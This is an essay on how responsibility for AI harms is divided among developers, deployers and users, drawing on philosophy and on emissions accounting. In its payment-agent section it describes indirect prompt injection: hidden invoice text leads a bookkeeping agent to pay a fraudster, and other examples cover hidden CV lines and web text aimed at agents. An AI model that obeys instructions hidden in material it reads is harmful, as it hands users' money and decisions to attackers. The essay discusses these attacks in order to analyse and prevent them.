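# Dividing responsibility for AI harms among developers, deployers and users

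## The AI supply chain and what it means to be responsible

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, several parties have usually contributed. One company trained the underlying model, another built it into a product, and a person or firm used the product. Courts have to decide who pays the victim. Regulators have to decide who should have prevented the harm, and the companies bargain over the same question in their contracts. The difficulty is older than AI. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands, and greenhouse gas accountants face it when several companies in a supply chain contribute to the same emissions.

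### From training to use

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the chain in terms of four positions. The developer creates and trains the model. The deployer adapts it to a particular use and offers it as a product or service, or runs it under its own authority; one chain may contain several deployers. The user gives the deployed system its tasks. At the far end stands the recipient, who feels the effects without having had any part in producing them, and who is often the victim. (The European Union's AI Act uses other words: it calls the developer of a system its "provider", and its "deployer" is the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.)

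*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that makes a tool to examine lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The company buys a voice recognition model from another firm so that doctors can dictate comments, then sells the combined product to a hospital, which uses it on patients. If a dictated comment is recorded wrongly and a patient is harmed as a result, the voice recognition firm, the toolmaker and the hospital all had some part in the error.

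Each party knows and controls something different. The developer has the training data and test results and can change the model itself, but it mostly doesn't know what people will do with the model. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a change in what developers make. A firm that built a system for one task knew its final use and often worked on it with the customer. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and the law is generally reluctant to hold makers of general tools, such as telephones, liable for what others do with them. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should be excused, because developers keep access to the core of the system, decide what to release, and are so few that everyone further down the chain depends on their choices.

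The deployer knows which tools the system can reach, whose data or money it handles, and what safeguards surround it. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, held the deployer primarily responsible for privacy and security because it picks the model vendor, sets the access controls and decides what to log. This argument fits a well-staffed deployer better than a small one. Many deployers are smaller and less technically capable than the developers they buy from, and Brown warns that a small business selling to the public may be unable to fix a fault further up the supply chain.

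Users best understand the task and what will go wrong if the system fails at it, but they often know little about how it might fail. According to Reed and colleagues, this is because suppliers keep what they know about risks confidential or have never noticed them, and because some risks arise only when components from different firms interact. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, widen this gap because the user sets the goal and the agent selects the means. Users can therefore know exactly what they asked for without knowing how the agent did it.

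The roles of developer, deployer and user are less distinct in practice than in theory. Between developer and deployer there are firms that host models, firms that adapt them and firms that integrate them into larger software. A deployer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on its own data. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can then cleanly separate the behaviours that came from the developer's work from those that came from the deployer's. One company can also hold all three roles. Anthropic is both developer and deployer because it trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on them. When its own engineers work with Claude Code, it is also the user. An outsider harmed by that work would have a single company to deal with, and any division of the blame would be an internal matter.

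### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about who is responsible for an AI harm are sometimes answering different questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguishes four senses of "responsibility".

Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the harm, however minor. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A lapse counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without the lapse.

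Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, means deserving blame. An outcome is a party's own doing if the party was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, the party must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people may expect of one another.

Liability means being subject to a legal sanction, which in most disputes over AI harm is compensation. In common-law countries, the main basis for liability is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that this kind of harm falls within the scope of the duty.

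Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, including the duty to prevent harm, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues also say that, to be fair, such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the means at hand, and consistent with the party's other duties.

An AI system can cause harm and can have tasks to perform. On this account, however, it cannot deserve blame or owe money, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. People or companies must therefore bear the blame and owe any money due.

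A party can be responsible in one of the four senses without being responsible in the others, as an invented collision at sea in the same work shows. A crewless cargo ship is under remote control when the connection fails, and it switches to autonomous mode. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, the image classifier cannot identify the crewed vessel ahead, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. The remote operator's failure to steer clear helped cause the collision, but the operator is not to blame for it, because steering was impossible without a connection. The operator may be to blame for not raising an alarm, if that was still possible. Someone else may have to pay compensation, and Porter and colleagues suppose that a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. The owner had a duty to keep the cameras clean on every voyage, whether or not an accident occurred.

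A party can also owe compensation without deserving any blame. Employers pay for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability), and manufacturers can owe damages for a defective product even if they took reasonable care (strict liability). Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but vicarious liability fits that condition awkwardly because the employer pays for harm that someone else caused.

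Who is held liable also depends on what a victim can prove. In the collision example, Porter and colleagues expect claimants to be tempted to pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because a dirty lens is much easier to prove in court than a fault in a classifier. The person nearest the accident is often the easiest target. Porter and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink" when the burden is legal and a "moral crumple zone" when the burden is blame. Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable even though the engineering failures behind the crash were well documented.

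### The payment-agent case

We can compare ways of dividing responsibility by applying them to the same invented case. A developer releases a language model, knowing from its own tests that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A deployer uses the model to build a bookkeeping agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The deployer ships the agent without a payee check, which is ordinary software that compares the account on each payment with the one on file for that supplier. The user, an accounting firm, runs the agent to pay its clients' bills. An invoice arrives with an instruction in invisible text to send the money to a different account. The agent prepares the payment and requests approval, and the user approves it without reading it. One of the firm's clients loses $1 million.

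The fraudster who wrote the invoice deserves the most blame, but we will assume that nobody can find him or the money, as is common in such frauds. The client did nothing wrong, so responsibility has to be divided among the developer, the deployer and the user.

Every element of the story has a counterpart in practice. Security specialists call the trick indirect prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that it works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler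 had found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to send cryptocurrency.

It is also realistic that the developer knew about the weakness, since developers test for it and have reduced it a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes the company's tests before release, and according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 of the card's scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous model to 2.0%. A developer with such results knows of the flaw, has measured how often it leads to failure, and sells the model anyway because the rate is low. David C doubts that anyone will bring the rate to zero, so he advises the builders of AI systems to rely on safeguards that contain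 no language model and that limit what the system can do. The missing payee check would have been such a safeguard.

On unread approvals, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that review becomes habitual. The figure should be read with caution, because most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands that an attentive reader would also have approved, and because Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes most prompts. Still, a safeguard that depends on a person reading the hundredth request as closely as the first is weak, and a duty to read every request that closely may fail the test of being achievable.

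The case comes in two versions, which differ only in what each safeguard could have done.

In version A, the payee check would have blocked the payment, and anyone who read the approval request would have seen that the account was wrong. Either safeguard would have prevented the loss, which therefore required the flaw, the missing check and the unread approval together.

In version B, the payee check would only have raised a flag for the user to read, and the request looked normal without the flag, so stopping the payment would have taken both the check and a careful reading. The loss therefore required the developer's flaw and either the missing check or the unread approval.

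| What is put right | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million lost | $1 million lost |
| The model's flaw only | No loss | No loss |
| The payee check only | No loss | $1 million lost |
| The user's reading only | No loss | $1 million lost |
| The check and the reading | No loss | No loss |

In Version B, the deployer can say that a check would have changed nothing because the user would have ignored the flag, and the user can say that reading would have changed nothing because there was no flag to read. Both statements are true, but if both excuses succeed, only the developer is left responsible, even though the deployer and the user could together have prevented the loss. The NESS test avoids this result by counting a lapse as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the loss. The flaw and the missing check were together sufficient,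 and so were the flaw and the unread approval. Under this test, all three parties are causes in both versions.

Blame is less evenly shared. The developer knew of the weakness but could not remove it entirely, so its blame depends largely on whether it did what it could and warned its customers. The deployer left out a conventional safeguard. The user neglected a simple task, though in version B doing it would not have revealed anything wrong. Compensation may be divided differently again. The client has a contract with the user but probably not with the developer or deployer, and contractual duties seldom extend to outsiders. The user is therefore the obvious party to sue and could end up as the liability sink.

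Several proposals assign the duty to prevent harm according to control. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each task to the party with the information and capability to carry it out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the idea to liability. It proposes that whoever controls a layer of the system is liable for failures in that layer, and that a downstream firm does not become liable for layers beyond its control just because it is named as the owner. This approach guards against software providers pushing risk management onto end users who have little practical control, a habit described in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). It works well where a single party holds the relevant control. In the payment-agent case, three parties each held a relevant control, so the principle gives each of them a duty but does not indicate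 how to split the $1 million.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but would also weigh each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Here those measures implicate different parties. The developer knew most about the weakness, the deployer could have protected all its customers with one piece of software, and the user had the last chance to stop the payment. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide whether they are dividing the blame, the financial cost or the duty to prevent the next loss, which measures to use, and whether the shares must add up to 100%.

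## The problem of many hands

In the payment-agent case, three parties each did something wrong, so each seems to bear some responsibility. Philosophers, however, took up such cases because they worried that when enough people contribute to a harm, nobody is responsible for it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and acted freely and knowingly.

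Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reviews that work and lists four levels at which the problem arises. First, no single person in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Second, different groups write different modules and take others from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, where software runs a machine, engineers may be unable to tell whether the code, the hardware or the connection between them failed. The people closest to an accident are therefore often not the people who made the decisions that led to it.

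*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel and five co-authors, gives a stricter definition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book defines the problem as occurring when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. The book describes a separate version for each of five senses of responsibility, including blame, liability and obligation. A case can be a problem of many hands in one sense but not another. If a statute makes the deployer pay for the client's loss regardless of fault, liability is settled, but there may still be nobody to blame.

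### Nobody, somebody or everybody

Thompson described a difficulty in working out who is responsible, while van de Poel and his co-authors describe a situation in which no individual is responsible. People use "the problem of many hands" for both, and also for a third situation, in which everyone is responsible but only slightly. The three have different remedies, so it matters which one we are dealing with.

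The first claim is that nobody meets the conditions for blame. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who later called this a responsibility "void", warned in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that writers on joint action are too quick to find such shortfalls. Many apparent voids rest on bad excuses, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuses one person, it also excuses each possible substitute, until nobody is responsible for something that all of them were ready to do. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Like the NESS test, this rule makes both the deployer and the user causes of the loss in version B.

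Ignorance is another common excuse. Thompson accepts it only when the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. He does not require a manager to have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A developer that has measured how often its model obeys hidden instructions therefore cannot be excused because it did not foresee the ones in this particular invoice.

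A real responsibility void can arise when each firm tests its own component properly but the components fail in combination, in a way that none of the firms could have discovered. Each firm then has a good excuse. It is also doubtful that the firms form a group that could be held responsible instead, since they share no aim and may not know of one another. Van de Poel and his colleagues use the term "occasional collection" for people who have no common aim but can still reasonably be expected to join forces to prevent harm. That expectation is fairer for firms in an AI supply chain than for strangers in a street, because a contract connects each firm to the next.

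Sometimes a responsible person exists, but nobody can find out who it is. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, Van Hees treats the problem of many hands as a shortage of evidence and looks for procedures that would lead the people involved to reveal the truth. If the deployer in the payment-agent case had kept no logs, the client might never have learned whether the model had followed the hidden text or the deployer's software had misread the account number. Logs and duties of disclosure would solve that problem, but a theory of blame would not. Finding the responsible person is harder in AI than in most industries because developers train some models on the outputs of others. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, explain that an investigator cannot reliably trace such an output to a single source.

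In the remaining situation, we know who contributed, but each contribution looks too small to account for the harm. Thompson gives oil spills and financial crises as examples. He writes that the damage exceeds the sum of individual faults, even after investigators have assigned all the blame that individuals deserve. The parties may also be responsible for different things, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In the payment-agent case, the developer could accept responsibility for the model's obedience to hidden text, the deployer for the agent's unguarded access to payments, and the user for one careless approval, but none of them would have accepted responsibility for the client's missing $1 million.

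In Version A, we know what each party did, each could have done otherwise, and each lapse was necessary for the loss. It is a problem of many hands only if each of the three contributors deserves less blame than a sole contributor would.

### The responsibility gap

The "responsibility gap", which many writers on AI mention together with many hands, has a different origin. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, but if the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that keep learning during use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict their behavior.

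One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, and the delay causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will minimise total waiting time in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible for it.

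The gap would be just as wide if a single company designed, built, owned and operated that elevator. Conversely, a problem of many hands can arise even when the technology is entirely predictable. A bridge can collapse because the designer, the contractor and the inspector each cut a corner, even though the steel behaved exactly as expected.

Matthias infers too quickly from "nobody could predict this act" that "nobody is responsible for it". In a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers, and that concession applies to many cases. Nobody could have known that the payment agent would obey this invoice, but the developer knew that the model would sometimes obey an invoice like it. People decided to release the model, connect it to a payment system and approve its requests in bulk. A responsibility gap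 remains where even the kind of failure was unforeseeable, and it makes the problem of many hands worse because every party can more credibly claim ignorance.

### How AI supply chains spread responsibility

Many people work on a model before anyone uses it. Cooper and colleagues trace this work from the people who define the task and choose the data, through those who pick and train a model, to those who monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow at each later step. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, so many people at that company have shaped the final model too.

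For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they almost always described dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team.

Participants' views on who was responsible for preventing harm depended on their own position in the supply chain. A researcher who worked on a general method for optimising models could think of no misuse particular to his method. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Further down the chain, an engineer who had built machine-translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility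 for the underlying framework, which others had written. He expected the client who deployed the service to deal with any bias in the translations. Even near the end of the chain, a technical lead whose firm sold virtual reality services to the defence industry did not take on the responsibility himself, and was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a person working on one part can ignore the details of the rest. Modularity makes large programs manageable, and they argue that engineers come to apply it to people as well as to code. A growing client base has a similar effect. One participant knew all his clients and was confident that none did harm, but he expected to lose track once he had 10,000.

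The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and the interviews took place before the current generation of AI agents. The interviews also record what engineers believe about their responsibility, and some of them suggest that those beliefs may be wrong. A client asked one participant's team for software to track garment workers' movements, and she noticed in the videos that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. By her own account, she saw the harm because she had looked at the data, and once she had seen it, she could act on it even though it was outside her module.

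Often, though, each firm can see only part of the supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing how a system was made and how people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both. The chain may also change from one run to the next, since the result of one service can determine which service receives the data next. In the payment-agent case, the developer may never have heard of the accounting firm, and the client may never have heard of the deployer.

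Firms partly create the horizon themselves. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers run their models on their own servers, reserve the right to change or withdraw them at any time, and disclaim liability in their contracts for what customers do with them. Providers usually check little about who their customers are. A provider that could ask but chooses not to is ignorant in a way that Thompson does not excuse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' "know your customer" checks, though they admit that these would extend a provider's view by only a step or two.

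### The moral crumple zone

Blame that in theory is shared among many people may in practice fall on one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that an operator with little control over a failure can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker.

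The Uber crash shows how blaming one driver can obscure a company's failures. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night in March 2018 when the test car hit her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also listed many failures by Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other object to bicycle, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board criticised the company for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation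 that usually works.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The objection to this outcome is that she alone was held criminally responsible. She was not an innocent scapegoat, because she had failed at the one task she was there to do.

An essay on AIhub adds that operators also prevent most failures before anyone notices, and that the AI then gets credit for the resulting reliability. The accounting firm in our example may have caught a dozen unusual payments over the previous year. The deployer could have advertised the agent's clean record, and would still blame the firm for approving the thirteenth.

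### Does blame shrink when people share it?

If the contributors to a harm divide the blame for it, each new contributor reduces the blame the others deserve, and a company in a long enough supply chain deserves hardly any. This reasoning depends on three premises: that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for a harm, that each contributor holds only a share of it, and that people deserve blame in proportion to their shares.

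Responsibility for a harm is not a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. In *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, the philosopher Neil Levy imagines two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, either bullet being enough to kill her. Each is fully responsible for her death, so in percentage terms their responsibility adds up to 200%. The total can also fall below 100%. In *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, Levy and Alberto Giubilini point out that a lawless atmosphere in a group may make its members less responsible for what they do without making the group responsible instead. In 2021, Alex Kaiserman named the belief in a fixed amount the "pie fallacy". A person's responsibility depends on the person, the outcome and the relation between the two, so discovering a second culprit does not change it.

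Either assassin could have killed the mayor alone, whereas in version A no lapse was enough by itself. This difference makes the fixed amount harder to defend. If any one of the three parties had corrected its lapse, the client would have kept the whole $1 million. Each party therefore made a difference of $1 million, and the three differences add up to $3 million.

Levy adds that people do tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, and lower their estimate of one party's responsibility once they have identified another's. This may help explain the Tempe case, where the video of a distracted driver makes it easy to feel that the question of responsibility has been answered.

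Derek Parfit attacked the second premise, which he called the share-of-the-total view, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are stuck in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth rescuer would take your place. If you count your share of the lives saved, joining the other three counts as saving 25 people and going elsewhere as saving only ten, so you should join. Yet 100 people survive if you join and 110 if you go elsewhere. Parfit concluded that you should ask what difference your act would make rather than what your share of the result would be.

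The same mistake is possible with harms. Suppose the deployer in version A had known that the loss was coming and that nobody else would stop it. If it had counted only a third of the loss as its own doing, it would have refused to spend $400,000 on a check that would have saved $1 million.

Parfit was writing about how to act, however, and people may use shares to assign blame afterwards without using them to make decisions. His alternative also doesn't cover version B, where neither the deployer nor the user could have made any difference alone. For such cases, Parfit added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Gunnar Björnsson gives a similar case in *Being implicated*. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear a man crying for help under a fallen beam. Lifting it would take two of them, but none of them goes to look. No one person's indifference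 explains the man's death, since one rescuer would have failed, but Björnsson holds that we can properly be indignant at all three over it.

Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person who contributes to a harm with others can be just as blameworthy as a person who does it alone. If version A had a fourth careless party, such as a hosting company that ignored a warning about the invoice, the user would still have approved the payment without reading it, with the same knowledge and the same opportunity to read. Reducing the user's blame from a third to a quarter would make it depend on something the user did not do and had never heard of.

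"Fully blameworthy" here means that the involvement of others does not reduce a person's blame. People can all be fully blameworthy in this sense without being equally or seriously at fault. A user who was slightly careless, for example, is still only slightly at fault. Zimmerman's argument is therefore compatible with Thompson's observation that small faults can add up to a harm much larger than any of them.

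Other people can also affect how much blame someone deserves without taking a share of it. If the deployer had promised in writing that its software checked every payee, the user would have had some reason to read less carefully, and we would blame the user less for relying on the promise. A company that says "others were involved too" has not offered an excuse unless it explains how the others' involvement changed what the company knew or could do.

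So the argument fails for blame. It works better for money because the total loss is fixed, and a client who lost $1 million should not receive $3 million. Kaiserman rejects the idea of a fixed amount of responsibility, but in *Partial Liability* (2017) he defends dividing liability. He holds that private lawsuits over harm are meant to make wrongdoers repair the losses they have caused, and that a defendant should therefore pay only in proportion to how much its wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

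One reply is that there are no such proportions. Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causation does not come in degrees. Kaiserman's proposal needs a measure of contribution, and whether a good one exists is a separate technical question. Another reply is that the deployer in version A can hardly say it caused only part of the loss, since its check would have prevented all of it.

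The most serious difficulty is that the fraudster also contributed to the loss but cannot be made to pay. Suppose half of the contribution was his. The developer, the deployer and the user would then owe $500,000 between them, and the client would bear the rest. Kaiserman can answer that none of the three should pay for what a criminal did. But the purpose of a payee check is to stop criminals, so it would be strange if the criminal's part in the loss reduced what the deployer owes for omitting the check. Many courts avoid this outcome through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full sum from any one liable party.

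### Duties instead of shares

Some philosophers would spend less effort on dividing blame and more on deciding who should do what. Robert Goodin, in *Apportioning Responsibilities* (1987), distinguished responsibility for a past harm from responsibility for a task. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same task. Two lifeguards, for example, can each have a duty to watch the whole pool, and neither duty is reduced by the other.

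Iris Marion Young developed a forward-looking model of responsibility in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), with sweatshops as a leading example. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not wronged the person who sewed it in the way that an abusive factory owner has. But the shopper, the brand and the factory owner all take part in the process that produces the bad conditions, and Young held that this gives each of them a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act together. Young meant this responsibility to supplement blame and liability, which would still apply to identifiable wrongdoers.

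Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's book, that a person who neglects a forward-looking responsibility must at some point become blameworthy for the neglect. Otherwise people could put off their duties indefinitely without consequences. In later work, Thompson answers this objection by proposing that organisations appoint particular people to watch for structural faults and correct them. If they fail, "we will know whom to blame", even if many other people helped to cause the next disaster. Thompson says these overseers should be independent and well informed, but concedes that the two requirements conflict, because the best information about an organisation comes from long experience inside it.

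Thompson also warns against looking only to the future. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks chose not to assign individual blame, saying it wanted to give a full account and identify lessons. Thompson found this puzzling, since nobody can separate a bad structure from a bad decision without examining who decided what. An AI supply chain presents a further obstacle because it has no head office that could appoint an overseer. A regulator would have to appoint one, or the firms would have to agree on one in their contracts.

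These approaches assign blame differently in version A. If blame divides equally, each party deserves a third of it and could reduce its share by finding a fourth culprit. If blame does not divide, each party's blame depends on its own lapse, so none can reduce it by pointing to the other two. The deployer is then most to blame because its safeguard was the easiest to provide.

Under Goodin and Young's approach, the deployer should install the payee check, the developer should keep reducing the model's failure rate and publish it, and the user should arrange its work so that someone reads any request to pay a new account. Each duty falls wholly on one party because a task such as installing a payee check can't be divided into shares, and in version A, fulfilling any one of the duties would have saved the money. But these duties concern future conduct, so they don't determine who should repay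 the $1 million the client has already lost.

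## How emissions accounting assigns emissions to several parties

Greenhouse gas accountants have been dividing emissions among many contributors for decades, and each of their methods implies an answer to who should repay the client's $1 million. Emissions are easier to divide than harms because tonnes from different chimneys add up, whereas in version A of the payment-agent case each of three lapses accounts for the entire loss. Even so, accountants disagree about which parties to assign emissions to.

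### Five ways to assign 100 tonnes

Suppose a mine sells coal to a steelworks for $40,000. The steelworks burns the coal, releases 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells its steel to a builder for $100,000. The builder makes a footbridge and sells it to a town for $200,000. For simplicity, the mine and the builder emit nothing, and no firm buys anything beyond the coal and the steel. Five accounting schemes would assign the 100 tonnes as follows.

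| Scheme | Mine | Steelworks | Builder | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Extraction-based | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income-based | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Production-based accounting assigns emissions to whoever releases them. Countries report to the United Nations on a version of this basis, counting the emissions released on their own territory. Governments have legal authority over those sources, and Winkler, Rogelj and Gilbert write in *Emissions Responsibility Accounting* that the resulting statistics are highly accurate. But a country can lower its reported emissions by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Winkler and colleagues cite official figures for the United Kingdom in 2017, when 460 million tonnes of emissions were released on its territory and 772 million came from producing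 everything it consumed.

Consumption-based accounting assigns all the emissions to the final buyer. A country's total is the emissions on its territory, minus those from making its exports, plus those from making its imports. According to *Income-based environmental responsibility* (Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2012), China has favoured this approach because about a fifth of its emissions came from making goods for export.

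For a whole economy, the calculation needs a table of what each industry buys from every other. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating CO2 emissions associated with digital economy sectors through whole supply chain*, calculate the emissions embodied in final purchases as f(I − A)⁻¹y, where y lists the final purchases, f lists each industry's emissions per dollar of output, and A lists the inputs each industry buys per dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, and the inverse (I − A)⁻¹ adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on back through the supply chain. The $200,000 bridge needed $100,000 of steel, and each $1,000 of steel accounted for one tonne of carbon dioxide, so the town is assigned 100 tonnes.

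Extraction-based accounting assigns emissions to whoever took the fuel out of the ground. *Links in the chain* (2011), a Carnegie Institution release about research by Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Glen Peters, presents the case for regulating fossil fuels where they are extracted, since a company can't move a coal seam to a country with laxer rules as it could a factory. The researchers found that regulating extraction in China, the United States, the Middle East, Russia, Canada, Australia, India and Norway would cover 67% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

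A dispute over a planned coal mine in Cumbria shows why this choice matters. The British government approved the mine in 2022, accepting the developers' claim that it would be "zero carbon" although steelworks would burn the coal. The High Court quashed the approval in 2024. Willis (2024) explains in *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* that United Nations rules count the burning only at the steelworks, and that English planning policy left open whether to consider it at the mine. Willis had publicly opposed the project, but her point about accounting doesn't depend on that. Counting emissions at only one place can obscure ways of cutting them elsewhere. A carbon price on extraction might push steelmakers towards hydrogen, and counting emissions at the building site might persuade builders to use less steel or recycled steel.

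Income-based accounting assigns emissions to the people whose wages, profits and rents depended on them. In practice, these are the workers and owners of firms up to and including the one that released the gases. The steelworks sold the steel for $100,000, paid $40,000 of that to the mine and kept $60,000 for its own workers and owners, so the method assigns 40 tonnes to the mine and 60 to the steelworks. It assigns none to the builder, which earned more than either but only after the coal had burned, so its income enabled none of the emissions.

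The formula, v(I − B)⁻¹f, reverses the consumption formula. Here v lists the income earned in each industry, and B records the fraction of each industry's output that goes to each of the others. Some descriptions of the method are less precise. For example, *Towards a unified carbon accounting landscape* (McDonald, Hernandez Galvan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as dividing a chain's emissions according to the value each party adds. Taken literally, that would give the builder 50 tonnes, because the builder added half the value of the bridge.

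Marques and colleagues calculated the emissions of 112 countries and regions in 2004 by production, consumption and income. Each scheme distributed the same world total of 21,731 million tonnes, so none counted a tonne twice, but the totals for individual countries varied widely between schemes. Norway, a large exporter of oil and gas, had 52 million tonnes by production, 47 million by consumption and 143 million by income. The choice of scheme can also change how industries rank. In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, Wang, Cai and colleagues ranked the core digital industries third of 42 sectors by consumption but eleventh by production.

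### Sharing a tonne between seller and buyer

Three of these schemes assign all the emissions to one party. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, thought this unrealistic, since a supplier causes the emissions directly but does so at the buyer's request. They wanted a rule that would give every party in a chain a share of the emissions, with the shares still adding up to the total.

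The simplest such rule is for each seller to keep half and pass half on to its buyer. In the bridge chain, the steelworks would keep 50 tonnes and pass on 50, of which the builder would keep 25 and the town would receive 25. But if a dealer bought the steel and resold it unchanged, the dealer would take 25 tonnes, leaving the builder and the town with 12.5 each. Their shares would halve even though the steel and the bridge were the same. Firms could therefore reduce their reported emissions by splitting themselves up or trading through intermediaries.

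To prevent this, Lenzen and colleagues tied the share that each firm keeps to the value it adds:

share kept = value added ÷ net output

Value added is a firm's sales minus what it paid for inputs. Net output is its total sales minus sales within its own industry, which in the bridge chain equals its total sales. The steelworks added $60,000 of the steel's $100,000 value, so it keeps 60 of the 100 tonnes and passes on 40. The builder added $100,000 of the bridge's $200,000 value, so it keeps half of those 40 tonnes, and the town receives the remaining 20. A dealer who resells the steel at cost adds no value, so it keeps none of the emissions and the other shares stay the same.

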